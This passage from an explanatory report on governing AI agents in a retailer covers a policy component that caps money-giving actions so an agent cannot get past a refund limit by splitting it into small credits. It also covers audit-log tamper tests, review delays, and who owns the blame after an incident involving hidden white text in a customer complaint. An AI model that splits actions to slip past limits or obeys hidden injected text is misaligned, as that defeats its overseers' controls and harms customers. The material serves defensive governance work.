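The retailer couldn't use that example unchanged, because its agent has to read a customer's record and then email the customer. Another of Tallam's rules fits better. It applies approval limits to any action that gives away money, whichever tool the agent uses, so the agent can't avoid the refund limit by issuing several small credits.

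Tallam built the decision component and tested it with simulated agents and controls. The component calculated the agent's permissions correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, and a typical decision took 5 to 15 microseconds. In another test, Tallam deleted one record at a time from an audit log protected by linked hashes. Checking the hashes detected 88.2% of the deletions but missed those at the end of the log. When the system also kept a separate record of the latest entry, it detected all of them.

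These results show that the component follows its own rules quickly and correctly, but Tallam didn't connect it to a live agent, so they don't show how well the design protects a working company. Few agent programs currently reveal a plan before they start on it, so the component may have no plan to check. Tallam also says that the design can't improve a bad action that the agent has permission to take. For example, a refund under the 300-day policy would go through if it was within the spending limit.

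### Delay, paperwork and blame

People may avoid joint reviews that take too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster adoption, but the problem is believable, and an agent that nobody has reported is worse than one that had a hurried review.

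Slow reviews are best kept for the changes that need them. Markovic describes a classification tree that the Brazilian bank Bradesco uses to set a project's risk level and controls, based on a few questions such as whether the project involves personal data. The retailer's three questions could work similarly, with a deadline of two working days for a joint review. Until the review is finished, the agent could draft emails for staff to send.

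Paperwork is a fair complaint too, but the joint risk entry can lead someone to restrict the email tool. That is a better reason to keep it than the common legal defence of such records. Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem* argues that written decision rights and ownership records are security work because they help a company prove that it took reasonable care. That proof may protect the company in court without protecting a customer's data. Fastly's CISO makes the related point that legal support and disclosure procedures don't repair systems. If an entry hasn't affected a decision or a test in a year, the retailer could probably shorten or drop it.

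The most serious objection to naming an owner is that the company may simply be choosing in advance whom to blame. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from a term that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced in 2019. The term describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) raises the same concern about security chiefs and reports experts' advice that authority should match accountability.

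To match their responsibility, the head of support would need the authority to refuse a new tool, pause the agent without asking anyone, see every test result and pay for repairs. The employee who pasted the complaint should not be blamed, because they followed the usual advice and couldn't see the white text. In ITPro, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." If a director overrules the head of support and keeps the unrestricted email tool, the risk entry should name the director instead.
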